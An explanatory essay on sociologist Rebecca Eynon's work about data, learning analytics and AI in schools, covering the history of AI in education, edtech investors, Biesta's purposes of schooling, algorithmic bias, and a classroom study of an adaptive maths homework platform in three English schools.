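# Rebecca Eynon on data, learning analytics and AI in schools

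## Who Rebecca Eynon is, and how AI came into schools

Rebecca Eynon is a sociologist of education and Professor of Education, the Internet and Society at the University of Oxford, where she holds a joint post at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Department of Education. She argues that data-driven and AI-based products change what schools do, often in ways that harm disadvantaged pupils, and that companies have too much say over schools. She co-edited the journal *Learning, Media and Technology* from 2011 to 2021, and the Academy of Social Sciences elected her a Fellow in March 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Rebecca Eynon elected to prestigious Academy of Social Sciences Fellowship* (2026). Her funders include the British Academy, the Economic and Social Research Council, the European Commission and Google, according to the University of Oxford's *Rebecca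 Eynon* page.

### Terms and approach

*Edtech* means both the digital technology used in education, such as classroom quiz apps and timetabling software, and the industry that sells it. *Datafication* means turning teaching, learning and school management into digital data that people can analyse and act on. *Education Data Futures* (Livingstone and Pothong, 2022), a collection of essays on children's data, includes the example of a pupil giving a fingerprint in the lunch queue.

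A maths homework website that logs every click, every answer and the time a pupil spends on each question is collecting fine-grained records called *digital trace data*. A head of department who uses these records to identify pupils who will probably struggle with the next test is doing *learning analytics*, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand, predict or improve their learning. If the site chooses each pupil's next question based on their earlier answers, it is an *adaptive platform*. *AIED*, short for artificial intelligence in education, is the name of both a research field and a class of products, such as programs that coach pupils through algebra problems step by step.

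Eynon takes a *socio-technical approach*, which means studying both how people build a technology and the institutions and interests around its use. For the maths website, researchers would click through the site to see what it rewards and sit in lessons to see what the teacher does with its reports. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Research foundations*, a statement of method for Eynon's current project in schools, rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool with straightforward benefits.

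Management theorists had earlier used the same name for a different idea. In the early 1950s Eric Trist and others at the Tavistock Institute in London studied British coal mines where new machinery had broken up the miners' small teams. They concluded that an organisation works best when it designs its machines and working groups to fit each other. They wanted the mines to run better. Eynon's approach comes from the sociology of technology and treats the aim itself as something people dispute, because a homework site may run perfectly and still serve the vendor better than the pupils. Research that asks whose interests and values educational technology serves, as well as whether it raises scores, is called *critical edtech research*. A study of who profits from the homework site's data would be an example.

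### Four threads

Much of the history comes from *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education* (Williamson and Eynon, 2020), an editorial Eynon wrote with Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh. They argue that AI came into education through several converging developments rather than a single line of technical progress. They described modern AI as software that learns from data and said it was not aimed at "superintelligences". Since then, leading AI companies have made superintelligence an explicit goal, and in 2025 Meta named a division after it.

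Academic researchers were the first to work on AI in education (AIED). They built computer tutors in the 1960s and 1970s, then founded a journal in 1989 and a society in 1993. Their ambitions were large early on. Roger Schank and Daniel Edelson, at a new institute funded by a consulting firm and the US Defense Department's research agency, wrote in 1989 that "AI people are in a unique position to improve education". In 1995, reviewers at RAND, an American research organisation, expected that such systems might transform schools and set them new goals. In 2016, Rose Luckin and colleagues, in a report published by the education company Pearson, imagined a marketplace of thousands of AI components whose data might make international tests unnecessary. Over those decades the techniques shifted from hand-written rules to statistical learning from large datasets, but the promises hardly changed.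 Companies and the military also funded the field early on, so its history is not one of pure research that business later took over.

Pearson is also the editorial's main example of commercial edtech. The company backed learning analytics, then AI tutors, and then launched AIDA, a smartphone app that adapts its responses to the student. Williamson and Eynon saw AIDA as decades of laboratory work turned into a consumer product for the private tuition market, which students pay for by subscription without a school having to choose it. They left open whether it would succeed. Larger sums were being invested elsewhere. Yuanfudao, a Beijing company with an AI-based homework platform, raised US$1 billion in spring 2020 as schools closed, a record for an edtech startup. In the United States, the funding organisations of Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg paid for personalised learning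 software, based on claims about attainment and inequality that Williamson and Eynon called highly contested.

The large technology firms came into schools by another route, selling "AI-as-a-service", ready-made tools that other organisations rent and build on. Pearson once put IBM's Watson system into its courseware. Amazon offered schools machine learning to identify pupils at risk, and Microsoft offered a kit for making chatbots that answer pupils' questions. AI can therefore reach a school through its digital infrastructure, without anyone there deciding to buy an AI tutor. In 2020, Williamson and Eynon thought the significance of this was still unclear. Michael Veale of University College London, writing in the collection that Livingstone and Pothong edited, is more definite. He says schools are coming to depend on a few companies for everything from devices to cloud storage, and that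 it is hard to justify spending on an alternative when the dominant product is free. He also grants that locally adapted systems struggle to match the scale and cost of the big firms' bundles.

From the 1990s, government officials who wanted to hold schools to account also built data systems to track progress against targets, and later analytics used their data. In England, the Behavioural Insights Team, known as the "nudge unit", worked with the inspectorate Ofsted on an algorithm that evaluates a school's records and highlights concerns for a human inspector. Webb, Gulson and Sellar, whose article the editorial introduces, regard platforms that predict which pupils are at risk as a further step, because they let authorities act on a forecast.

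Williamson and Eynon call their method genealogical. It starts from a present arrangement and traces the conflicts, alliances and accidents that produced it. Such a history can show that things might have gone otherwise, and who held money or authority at each turn. That is useful to a head teacher who keeps hearing that AI in schools is inevitable. But a genealogy does not measure how much each historical thread contributed, and knowing that an idea began in a sales department or a defence budget does not establish whether it helps pupils learn fractions. In their editorial, Williamson and Eynon quote the RAND reviewers' claim that tutoring systems improve learning but do not test it. The historian also chooses which threads to follow, and they say they have sketched only some of them. They also concede that critics knew very little about how teachers and pupils really use AI, and that no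 learning scientist represents that field in their special issue. Researchers still use this method. *The ex-machination of teacher education* (2026) applies a genealogical critique to teachers and generative AI.

### Who promotes AI in education

Eynon and her colleagues also asked the people involved what they wanted from AI. Eynon, Davies and Salveson (2018), in *Understanding the potential of AI for lifelong learning*, had already called for a critical look at the promise of "a technical solution to human learning". Two fuller studies followed, both with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, though neither portrays the technology industry favourably.

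For *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric* (2020), Eynon and Young interviewed 34 people (twelve from industry, twelve from universities and ten from policy bodies) and read policy documents and company websites. They used the social construction of technology, a theory that the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out in 1984. It holds that different groups see different things in the same technology, and that its design stays open until one version prevails. The academics treated AI as a methodology, a way to find out how people learn and to help them do it. For company staff it was what Eynon and Young call a legend, an old and popular story that has some truth in it and helps to sell products. Several spoke openly about this, and one dismissed the personalisation in some products as "lipstick on various pigs". The company staff built narrow, reliable systems and judged them by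 performance and revenue. Policy makers mostly used AI as rhetoric, to signal a modern education system, with little investment or regulation to support it.

Eynon and Young expect the commercial version of AI to win because governments have not contested it. Their evidence for this forecast is thin. The most direct is one policy interviewee's account of corporations persuading governments that technology was the answer, which often led to wasted money. The interviews also dealt mainly with adult and workplace learning, so extending the forecast to schools relies on earlier research about business lobbying in school reform. Eynon and Young acknowledge that their theory cannot show that one group's version of AI is better than another's. Their preference for AI that serves democratic education therefore has to rest on other work, chiefly by philosophers of education such as Gert Biesta.

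Davies, Eynon and Salveson (2020), in *The Mobilisation of AI in Education*, tried to map who was promoting AI in education. They took names and ideas from 20 interviews, ran 21 search phrases through Google and DuckDuckGo, and stored the results in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The graph held 64 entries, including 23 edtech companies and four academic institutions. Personalisation, the idea of fitting teaching to the individual, had 26 incoming links, more than anything else in the graph, while lifelong learning had five.

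To explain this, they turned to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described social life as a set of fields where people compete with money, contacts and reputation, and exchange one for another. Personalisation is vague enough that a charity, a ministry and a software firm can all endorse it, and they benefit from doing so. Century Tech, a British company that sells personalised learning software, won a prize from a University College London programme, which gave it academic prestige. It also gained a partnership with Capita, which had sold its management system to over 21,000 schools. Davies and colleagues see this as *solutionism*, which means treating a social or educational problem as one that technology can fix, without asking what the problem is. The innovation charity Nesta, for instance, suggested AI as an alternative for pupils whose parents cannot afford a private tutor.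 Davies and colleagues reply that schools with money and specialist staff will benefit most from the software, and the poorest schools least.

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their map is a snapshot from English-language searches. They found no leading sociologist of education on it, not even Neil Selwyn, a prominent critic of edtech, but they had not used "sociology" as a search term. Their explanation, that belief in personalisation spread mainly because it brought funding, is more open to challenge than the map. People may favour personalisation because they think it works, and Davies and colleagues cite a 2019 evidence review from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, which found that computer-assisted learning can be quite effective, particularly in maths. They set the review aside because nobody had independently tested products such as Century's and there was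 no agreed standard for what counts as personalised. Those are fair complaints about the vendors, but they do not show that funding was the main reason.

### The money behind edtech

Venture capital investment in edtech rose from US$500 million in 2010 to more than US$20 billion in 2021, according to the market analysts HolonIQ. In *Investigating the financial power brokers behind EdTech*, a chapter in Livingstone and Pothong's collection, Huw Davies, Eynon, Janja Komljenovic and Williamson looked at who was investing. They took HolonIQ's list of edtech "unicorns", companies worth over a billion dollars, and searched a business database for their investors. Of 424 investors, 361 had backed only one unicorn. Six had backed five or more, and the authors dropped two of those to keep the comparison balanced. That left GSV Ventures and Owl Ventures, which specialise in education, and Tiger Global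 and SoftBank Vision Fund, which do not.

The specialists campaigned as well as invested. GSV published reports, held large events with politicians and celebrities, and spoke of learning from "pre-K to gray" and of "weapons of mass instruction". The generalists promoted no particular vision of education and tended to invest later and in larger amounts. Across the four investors, the authors found a preference for platforms that collect data continuously, grow very fast and often sell directly to families, which leaves schools and regulators little chance to vet them.

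Counting unicorns is a rough way to identify powerful investors, because it ignores how much each one invested and what schools bought. The authors infer the effect on classrooms from investors' plans, but investors who decide which products exist still need customers to keep paying for them. The authors also expected investment to keep rising, and they treated BYJU's, an Indian tutoring company with an estimated value above US$22 billion, as fairly typical of the unicorns. BYJU's entered insolvency proceedings in 2024.

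### Williamson on England's AI tutors

Williamson's own work examines the companies' role in government programmes. A 2026 study of three years of policy on AI tutoring in England describes what Williamson calls "experimental futuring", in which officials build a prototype, pilot it in schools and expect to scale up a standard model nationwide. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, quotes the study's argument that a national standard conflicts with the idea of AI as "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". The funded partners include Pearson with the AI company Anthropic, and Google with the edtech firm Eedi, according to the summary in Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*.

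The UK government has a case for its AI tutoring programme. In *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, it asks up to eight companies to test their tools in schools and requires them to show how the tools will support disadvantaged pupils. It also says the tools could bring one-to-one tutoring to as many as 450,000 children on free school meals each year. The tools will be tested with teachers before a national launch, which is more than many earlier products went through. Williamson's objection still holds in one respect, because the programme sets out to make AI tutors work and has no stage at which the public decides whether schools should have them. The programme also makes part of Eynon and Young's findings out of date. In England, at least, AI policy has moved well past rhetoric, though companies still build the product.

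Williamson has since classified the groups now arguing over AI in education, using Eynon and Young's idea that each group constructs its own version of it. Downes reports that the groups include government agencies, evangelists and abolitionists. Another of Williamson's pieces examines the research that promoters might cite. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), it starts with the retraction of a high-profile paper on ChatGPT and argues that pressure for quick statistics has filled the field with poor comparisons and inflated results. If so, ministries have less reliable evidence than the number of published studies suggests.

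Eynon's recent writing tempers the critique of commercial power. *Toward a sociology of education and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 editorial she co-wrote with Shi, Selwyn and others, warns against "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and so helps to spread them. The editorial also avoids treating profit-making AI as simply the opposite of principled public education. It suggests that teachers who use ChatGPT for impersonal feedback may be doing so because their schools expect more of it than they can feasibly give.

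## The argument from theory: what data systems do to the purposes of schooling

*Datafication and the role of schooling* (Eynon, 2022) is Eynon's fullest argument that commercial products change teaching, which makes commercial influence over schools matter more. The book chapter relies more on educational theory than on fieldwork. Schools have long collected exam results and details of pupils' backgrounds, which England holds in a National Pupil Database. Eynon is more concerned with digital trace data, because software collects it continuously and can act on it while the pupil is still working.

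Eynon writes that policy makers and vendors present this data as the answer to almost every problem in education, with little clarity about what needs to change or why data would change it. Davies and colleagues described this solutionism, and Eynon places it in a long line of "technical fixes" whose promoters wanted to deliver education more efficiently. A ministry can spend years comparing ways to deliver lessons without deciding what purpose they should serve.

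### Biesta's three purposes

To bring that question back, Eynon uses the philosopher Gert Biesta's distinction between three purposes of education. *Qualification* means giving pupils the knowledge, skills and judgement to do things, from practising a particular trade to finding their way around modern culture. *Socialisation* is how pupils become part of existing social, cultural and political orders, which happens whether or not a school plans it. A school that makes pupils stand when an adult enters the room is socialising them. *Subjectification* is how pupils become able to think and act independently, as when a pupil decides that a textbook is wrong and argues the case.

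Biesta was originally writing about school league tables and international comparisons such as PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, in a 2009 article since translated into Italian as *La buona educazione in un'epoca di misurazioni* (2023). He grants that such figures have helped people argue from facts instead of opinions. But no fact about results can settle what schools should aim for, because that is a value judgement. A test may also be technically valid, meaning it measures what its designers intended, and still lack what Biesta calls normative validity, if they chose something easy to measure instead of something people value.

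### One dashboard, followed through

Suppose a school buys a dashboard that predicts who will fail GCSE maths, the exam pupils in England take at 16. The company has trained a model on the clicks, answers and final grades of earlier pupils. Every Monday the model gives each current pupil a probability of failing, and the dashboard shows everyone above 50% in red. One pupil, Jess, gets 58%.

On qualification, Eynon expects trace data to narrow the curriculum. Somebody has to turn a pupil's work into numbers before a computer can analyse it. Data scientists, or sometimes the algorithm, select the numbers that make the model fit best, and it isn't always clear what those numbers represent. If pupils who attempt forty questions a week tend to pass, attempting questions becomes a goal, and Jess's teacher sets her more of the short ones that the site can mark. An hour spent arguing about why a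 proof works leaves no record, so it doesn't improve her colour. Companies also choose much of these systems' content, and they save money by selling one version to everybody, which standardises what pupils learn and how they learn it.

Pupils may narrow their own work in the same way. In *The quantified self for learning* (Eynon, 2015), a journal editorial, Eynon considered what would happen if students tracked their studying as people track their steps. She accepted that there were likely benefits, including motivation, extra support and a better understanding of one's own habits. But hours revised and questions answered can become "a comfortable diversion" from learning. Eynon cited an ethnography of personalised learning by Beach and Dovemark, who found that when schools fixed the measures tightly, pupils adopted the approved behaviours and were less creative.

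The argument about socialisation starts from sociological research on how categories change the people in them. A label such as "underachiever" simplifies a messy reality and then shapes what the pupil and everyone else expects. Jess is at an age when people are working out who they are, and every Monday she sees a forecast that she will fail. She also gets used to software monitoring her work. Eynon reports a common worry among critical scholars that pupils who are constantly monitored at school will come to accept monitoring everywhere else for the rest of their lives. In the 2015 editorial, Eynon asked what happens when a mass of data contradicts people's sense of themselves as learners, which they build from particular moments they remember. Jess may remember being good at geometry but stop trusting that memory because the dashboard looks more scientific.

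The claim about subjectification depends most on philosophy. Vendors often say that automation frees teachers' time, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner said of teaching machines in 1961. Eynon replies that it also changes the teaching, because a packaged sequence of tasks replaces conversation between teacher and pupil. On Biesta's account, people become able to act for themselves only when others acknowledge and respond to what they do. Perhaps Jess's scores dropped because she has been trying out her own method, which works for only some equations. A teacher who read her working might ask her about it. The site instead marks the answers wrong, gives her an easier question and sends a reminder to practise. Such reminders are *nudges*, prompts that steer behaviour without forcing it. Eynon draws on other critics to argue that nudges can infantilise students and interrupt their attention, and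 that choosing what to attend to is part of learning to think independently.

### Why poorer schools may fare worse

Eynon argues that some teachers have much more freedom than others to work around a system they dislike. A well-staffed school can let a maths teacher who knows Jess overrule the dashboard, while a school that relies on temporary staff is more likely to follow its recommendations. Eynon takes this point from the legal scholar Elana Zeide, and adds that schools with fewer resources tend to choose more standardised, test-driven tools. A similar divide has begun to appear in online courses, where students who can pay get more human help and others get a bot. The 2015 editorial also argues that better-off families have more resources to contest what the data appears to show about their child.

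The most concrete evidence comes from Guy Roberts-Holmes and Alice Bradbury, who studied primary schools in the UK. In Eynon's account, children just below a pass mark missed arts lessons for intensive phonics classes, while staff left the high achievers to work on their own and treated the lowest group as hopeless cases. Amanda Spielman, then head of Ofsted, warned in 2017 that restricting the subjects low-attaining pupils can take most affects those from low-income families.

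### Bias in the model and outside it

The dashboard may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* (2024), Eynon examines such systems from their data to their use in the classroom. Past grades reflect poverty, so even a model trained on complete and accurate records will tend to predict lower grades for poorer pupils, a problem known as *historical bias*. Pupils with poor internet access generate less data, and school records of dyslexia partly reflect which families obtain a diagnosis. Developers may train one model for all pupils even when it works poorly for some groups, and they rarely report which groups they tested it on.

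More can go wrong once the school has the system. Somebody decided that 58% should appear as red, which makes a slightly worse than even chance look like a settled outcome. The school might also use the dashboard to decide who sits the easier version of the exam, where the top grades are unavailable, even though its makers never intended that use. Underestimating a student's risk of failure does harm too. Ryan Baker, a learning analytics researcher writing for the OECD, cites studies of models that may do this for some demographic groups, so that students who need support do not get it.

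Data scientists respond by choosing a mathematical definition of fairness and adjusting the model to meet it. Eynon calls this work essential but limited. Suppose, for example, that 40 out of 100 poorer pupils and 20 out of 100 richer pupils are going to fail. One definition of fairness requires the model to flag the same share of each group, say 30 pupils from each. At best, the model classifies 90% of each group correctly, which also satisfies a second common definition, equal accuracy. Yet ten poorer pupils who will fail get no help, while ten richer pupils get help they don't need.

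Choosing between definitions therefore means deciding whose mistakes matter most, and no definition addresses why twice as many poorer pupils were going to fail. This is what Eynon means by treating bias as socio-technical. A company can correct a model without changing the inequality that produced its data, and developers with little training in education or social justice may not notice that the inequality remains. The chapter explains how these systems could discriminate, but how much they do so in practice is "largely unknown", because few studies in education test for discrimination and most vendors do not mention it.

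### The limits of law and ethics codes

Hakimi, Eynon and Murphy (2021), in *The Ethics of Using Digital Trace Data in Education*, reviewed 77 peer-reviewed studies published between 2012 and 2019, most of them from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They classed 53 as conceptual discussions and only 14 as empirical, and just three of those 14 were set in schools. Across the whole review, 41 studies dealt with higher education and 17 with schools. Privacy, consent and data ownership came up in 50 studies, though only four explicitly discussed privacy for school-age pupils. Thirty-five studies, some of them among those 50, questioned whether the data and algorithms were valid. Hakimi and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. They also found that authors often used the word "ethics" without defining it.

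Seven of the studies discussed whether an institution that can foresee a student's failure has a duty to act. If the school sees Jess's 58% and does nothing, it may have failed her, but it may also have no spare teacher to help. The review found little guidance on this. Consent is also difficult, because the company inferred the prediction from other data rather than getting it from Jess, and pupils often cannot refuse a system that their school requires.

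Hakimi and colleagues follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi in arguing that complying with the law is necessary but not enough, because the law separates legal from illegal conduct and does not identify the best thing to do. The school could have a lawful basis for using Jess's data, store it securely and inform her parents, and the dashboard would still change the work her teacher sets. Eynon argues that lawmakers tend to treat trace data as just a larger set of ordinary records, so they regulate how schools handle it and miss how it affects what schools do. Henne and Gstrein, in *Governing the 'Datafied' School*, also find European data protection law inadequate here. Part of this criticism, though, is that privacy law doesn't address problems that other laws cover. A prediction that disadvantages one ethnic group, for example, may be unlawful discrimination however carefully the school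 handled the data.

Companies can also use their own ethics codes as a substitute for independent oversight, or to look concerned while changing little, which critics call "ethics washing". Even a conscientious firm would not satisfy Eynon. She quotes Felicitas Macgilchrist, who describes a "post-democratic moment" when decisions about education pass from publicly accountable officials and educators to the staff of private companies.

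### Participation, literacy and public debate

Eynon's main remedy is *participatory design*, in which the people who will live with a system help to decide what it does. They could use Biesta's purposes as an agenda. Jess's class might ask the developers to replace the red label with a list of topics to revise, and the teacher might want to record why a forecast looks wrong. In the 2024 chapter, Eynon adds that people should also be able to reject the system entirely. Eynon cites the precedent of the Citizen Schools of Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents, parents and teachers helped to decide budgets and the curriculum. This shows that ordinary people can help run schools, but not that they can redesign a product that a company sells in many countries.

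Eynon acknowledges that users are not automatically experts in what they need, and that participatory projects can still reinforce inequality. These projects also take staff time. A school too stretched to overrule a dashboard will also struggle to spare staff for design workshops, so they may reach better-off schools first.

The other remedy in the chapter is *data literacy*, which means understanding how people produce data, what it leaves out and whose interests it serves. Eynon prefers this to the fashion for teaching everyone to code, because coding does not lead to the same opportunities for everyone. Both remedies are meant to contribute to a wider public debate about what schools should use data for. Eynon hoped that the pandemic would start this debate, partly because of the exam controversies of summer 2020, when the government in England abandoned grades that its exams regulator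 had produced with an algorithm.

England has since moved towards part of this programme. A review of the national curriculum recommended strengthening digital literacy at every stage of school and replacing the Computer Science GCSE with a broader one in computing. Eynon welcomed the recommendations in November 2025, but objected to preparing pupils for an AI future as though it were already settled (*Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity for a more proactive response*, 2025). She argued that lessons should cover the companies that profit from AI and its environmental costs, and should help pupils to refuse or redesign it as well as use it. Pupils could, for instance, use coding to look for bias in an AI system, or design something that their own school needs.

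The same article warns that generative AI makes mistakes and is often biased, and that teaching pupils to catch the errors moves responsibility from the developers who built a faulty product to the children who use it. Eynon therefore wants regulation as well as lessons. The warning also applies to the 2022 proposals, because Jess could understand exactly how the dashboard works and still have no way to make the company fix it.

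### Testing the argument

Eynon presents the 2022 chapter as a complement to empirical studies, and she hedges most of its claims about how data systems affect pupils with words like "likely", "may" and "could". The best-supported claim is that schools under pressure from test scores sort their pupils and narrow their lessons, as Roberts-Holmes and Bradbury found. But Hakimi, Eynon and Murphy left work by those two researchers out of their review because it did not concern digital trace data. The evidence that poorer schools will use trace data differently is also indirect, since it extends earlier findings about computers in schools. The chapter offers theory but no measurements of subjectification. Biesta would probably reject any scale for it, so researchers would have to observe what happens between teachers and pupils.

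This makes it reasonable to ask whether exams and league tables are the main cause. If they are, a school that scrapped its dashboard would still take borderline pupils out of art. Biesta identified most of the damage to qualification before adaptive platforms were common in schools, and his later article *What is Education For?* argues that accountability and the demand for evidence restrict teachers' judgement. Eynon argues that the problems "are not new", but that data systems intensify them and make it harder for schools to move away from an exam-centred education. To establish that, someone would need to compare schools that face the same exams but use different amounts of data, and Eynon cites no such comparison.

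The answer is stronger for the other two purposes, because here the technology adds something that the older system lacked. Exams take place on a few days a year, whereas a platform can record every attempt. A platform can also choose a pupil's next question, which was never possible with league tables. The claim that companies decide what pupils learn is weaker in a subject like GCSE maths, where vendors have to follow content set by public bodies, though they still decide how pupils practise it.

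One apparent counterexample to the whole argument is a class where pupils practise fractions on an adaptive platform for twenty minutes and the teacher still discusses their longer work with them. The platform may well raise scores, since the J-PAL review found that computer-assisted learning can do so in maths. Passing maths gives a pupil more choices later, which is a gain in independence. Eynon, following Biesta, argues that higher scores do not settle whether a change is educationally desirable, because pupils learn from both the material and how a teacher or program presents it. That is a good reason to look for harm to the other purposes of schooling, but it does not show that there is any. Eynon's own texts leave room for benign uses. The 2015 editorial suggests that students discuss their numbers with a knowledgeable adult, or use them within a wider programme, to keep their attention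 on learning. The 2022 chapter attributes the loss of meaningful response only to "some systems".

The framework gives no way to weigh a gain in one purpose against a loss in another. MacAllister (2016) notes that Biesta avoids specifying what the purposes of education should be, and aims only to start a better discussion of them. Eynon leaves that decision to public debate and participatory design. A head teacher could therefore accept all three purposes, agree that the dashboard puts two of them at some risk, and still buy it because too many pupils are failing maths.

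## The evidence from classrooms: one maths platform in three English schools

Critics had so little data on the daily use of AI in schools that Williamson and Eynon called in 2020 for ethnographies, in which a researcher spends a long time in one place watching what people do. Eynon's current project, *Towards equity-focused EdTech*, is meant to provide such studies. Funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, its team spent a term in each of six English secondary schools, chosen to differ in location, wealth and pupils' backgrounds.

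Couceiro, Eynon and Hakimi (2026), in *Uncovering Edtech's Embedded Values*, report on three of the six schools. One researcher spent 10 to 14 weeks in each school and made 180 day visits in total, which works out at almost every school day. The data include 173 classroom observations, seven workshops with pupils, and 42 interviews with teachers, 67 with pupils and 18 with parents or carers.

The researcher used a *socio-technical audit*, which combines close inspection of the software with observation and interviews. The first step was a series of *walkthroughs*, in which the researcher went through the platform screen by screen as a pupil, a teacher and a school manager, noting what it makes easy, what it leaves out and what assumptions about users are built into it. The researcher then watched pupils use it in lessons, homework clubs and support rooms. In some interviews, people went through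 the platform while they talked. A walkthrough alone shows only how designers expect people to behave, and someone who only observes may see a pupil give up without knowing what task the software had just set.

### What teachers and pupils see

"Strobe Maths" is a pseudonym for an adaptive platform that schools across England use. These three schools used it mainly for compulsory homework. It builds a profile of each pupil's pace and performance from the first 100 questions, then sets "personalised" homework with support videos. The order of the questions is meant to help pupils remember what they have practised.

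A teacher who logs in sees a nearly empty page with a wide table across the middle. For each class, a coloured bar shows how many pupils have finished their homework (green), started it (yellow) or not begun (grey). One click opens a list of pupils, with those who have done least at the top. It shows the percentage of questions each pupil has answered correctly, roughly how many minutes they spent and the day they finished. A purple flag marks a pupil who has watched the video, tried a question six times and still got it wrong.

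Pupils see each week's homework marked green, orange or red. A week turns green only when every compulsory question is right, but pupils can retry a question until they get it right, so they can reach green by repeated guessing as well as by understanding the work.

Couceiro and colleagues conclude that the design promotes three "corporate values": completion, time on task and punctuality. "Corporate" is a questionable label, since teachers chased late homework long before such platforms existed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Practical principles for stakeholders*, the project's advice to designers, schools and policy makers, also accepts that a focus on completion gets pupils to spend longer on their work, which often helps them. The stronger claim is that the design influenced teachers' attention. Teachers in all three schools said they did not have time to look up pupils' individual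 answers, so they talked about minutes and lateness, which they could see with one click.

### Three schools, three sets of rules

Draymoor Academy, in a poor urban area of North West England, had the tightest rules. (The names of the schools and people are pseudonyms too.) The trust that runs the school made most decisions about technology, and teachers followed a prescriptive method built on repetition. Teachers put the list of pupils on the whiteboard, read out who would get a detention, and told one pupil that 25 minutes was not enough when the minimum was 40. Mercy, aged 12, thought the time rule unfair. Someone could spend 40 minutes, get 20% and escape detention, while Mercy could spend 12 minutes, get 90% and get one. A mother said her daughter had stopped at 78% after 40 minutes because she did not understand the rest. The school told the mother that the girl still had to spend the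 full hour online.

Milborough High, also in the North West, was friendlier and more competitive. The head of maths was proud of the school's global ranking for completion. One teacher told a Year 7 class it was the best in the year, and asked pupils to bring in questions they were stuck on "because we want to keep that 100% going". At Hawthorne Park, a girls' school in the South East with better resources and higher grades, pupils with unfinished work went to a lunchtime homework club where they could eat and chat. Even there, a teacher would glance at a pupil's record and tell her which weeks to finish, and one pupil said the platform was about "getting it done".

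The same dashboard therefore led to detentions in one school, a contest in another and a supervised lunch in the third. This supports Eynon's view that nobody can judge a technology apart from the institution using it. It also limits how far the company can be blamed. Strobe Maths counted Mercy's minutes, but the school decided to punish pupils for having too few and could drop that rule without changing any software.

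The comparison also fits Eynon's prediction that disadvantaged schools would apply such systems more rigidly, but three schools are too few to establish it. Draymoor differed from Hawthorne Park in its governance and teaching philosophy as well as its intake. All three schools had a higher share of pupils on free school meals than the national average, so the study includes no school with a wealthy intake.

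### Monitoring and workarounds

One parent called the platform "Strobe the snitch" because of its automatic emails about unfinished homework. A Draymoor teacher could see every attempt and how long it took, and told pupils so. Many pupils did not mind. Safiya, 14, always did her homework on time and wasn't bothered when teachers displayed the results. Malika, 12, wanted to know where she was going wrong. In *Targeted tech?* (2026), a collection of fieldwork extracts from the Oxford Internet Institute, another pupil describes feeling "really proud" to see their name on the class dashboard after two hours of revision.

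Couceiro and colleagues suggest that pupils accept the monitoring because society has taught them to see data collection as normal and necessary. That may be true, though Malika gave a sensible reason for wanting the information. The explanation also risks making the argument impossible to test, because if complaints are evidence of harm and contentment is evidence of conditioning, no pupil's answer could count in the platform's favour.

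Other reactions are harder to dismiss. Evie, 17, found it uncomfortable that a teacher could see every mistake in her working. Idris, 12, had concluded that pupils who finish quickly are "just generally smart". Eynon had predicted this kind of effect on pupils' sense of themselves in her theoretical work. Pupils at Hawthorne Park also complained that they lost access to their past work after three weeks while teachers could still see it, a problem the company could presumably fix without much debate about the purposes of schooling.

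Pupils in all three schools found ways to avoid the work. They guessed until an answer was right, paid classmates between £1 and £5 to do it, or photographed the question with an AI app such as Gauth or Photomath. Veronica, 13, said that an app cut her homework from 90 minutes to 30, and that without it she sat there crying. These workarounds also undermine the platform's adaptation, because it treats every answer as the pupil's own and may set harder questions after correct answers from an app. Eleri, 15, knew that Photomath would put her at the wrong level but used it anyway when she was really struggling.

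Couceiro and colleagues say that this emphasis on compliance undermined learning "altogether", which is more than their evidence supports. They did not measure what pupils learned, and pupils copied homework when it was on paper. The researcher watched pupils at school, so most of what the study reports about homework at home comes from interviews. The pupils interviewed were volunteers, although their needs and access to technology were fairly varied. Parents volunteered by email, which probably left out families with little access. The researcher did not have consent to walk through the platform as a parent.

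### Pupils who needed someone to ask

The study's most troubling findings concern disadvantage. Draymoor sent pupils who had broken its behaviour rules to an internal exclusion room instead of suspending them. The room had space for 27 pupils, but staff assigned about 70 to it each day, for anything from one lesson to a few days. Many had special educational needs or were still learning English. The school had put in computers so that pupils in the room would not fall behind, but fewer than a fifth were using the learning platforms at any one time. The member of staff in charge praised the effect on behaviour and did not mention learning. Jessica, 14, said she needed someone sitting next to her, and there were too few staff for that.

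At Milborough, pupils with special educational needs often had teaching assistants available when they used the same platform. One boy sometimes googled the answers, but when an assistant sat with him, he talked through the steps and checked what he knew. The contrast with the exclusion room suggests that the platform works best for struggling pupils when the school also provides the staff help it might hope to save money on. An exclusion room is an extreme setting, though, and some pupils there might have ignored a worksheet too.

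Reading was another obstacle. Couceiro (2026), in *New publication*, summarises a second article by the same three researchers, on an adaptive platform meant to improve literacy. Pupils needed to read reasonably well to use it. When they could not follow the text, no useful exchange between reader and text could take place. Couceiro and co-authors call these moments "transactional breakdowns". Three classroom episodes are too few to show how often this happens, but they reveal a flaw that an average score could hide. In another lesson observed for the project, a boy struggled to read many of the questions, could not always have them read aloud, and became visibly disheartened.

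Some pupils also lacked basic computer skills. In one music lesson described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital skills and literacies* (2026), three pupils copying their login details asked what the "@" sign meant. Their teachers said they spent a lot of lesson time on problems like this. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Disparities in digital infrastructure* (2026) describes a pupil writing a drama essay on a phone because the brother who lent the pupil his computer usually needed it for work. A platform that records only time spent and tasks completed would make this pupil look slow or idle.

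### Whether technology saves teachers time

Strobe Maths marks homework automatically, and the time this saves is a large part of its appeal. The project found that technology made some preparation quicker but created other work, such as managing devices and planning for when they fail. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reconfiguring teachers' time* (2026), a maths teacher describes asking AI for ten quadratics questions and getting ten that were equally difficult or varied wildly in difficulty. The teacher then had to pick the three that the class could manage. Another teacher had to tell both the pupil and the computer what to do, and wondered whether to turn the computer off.

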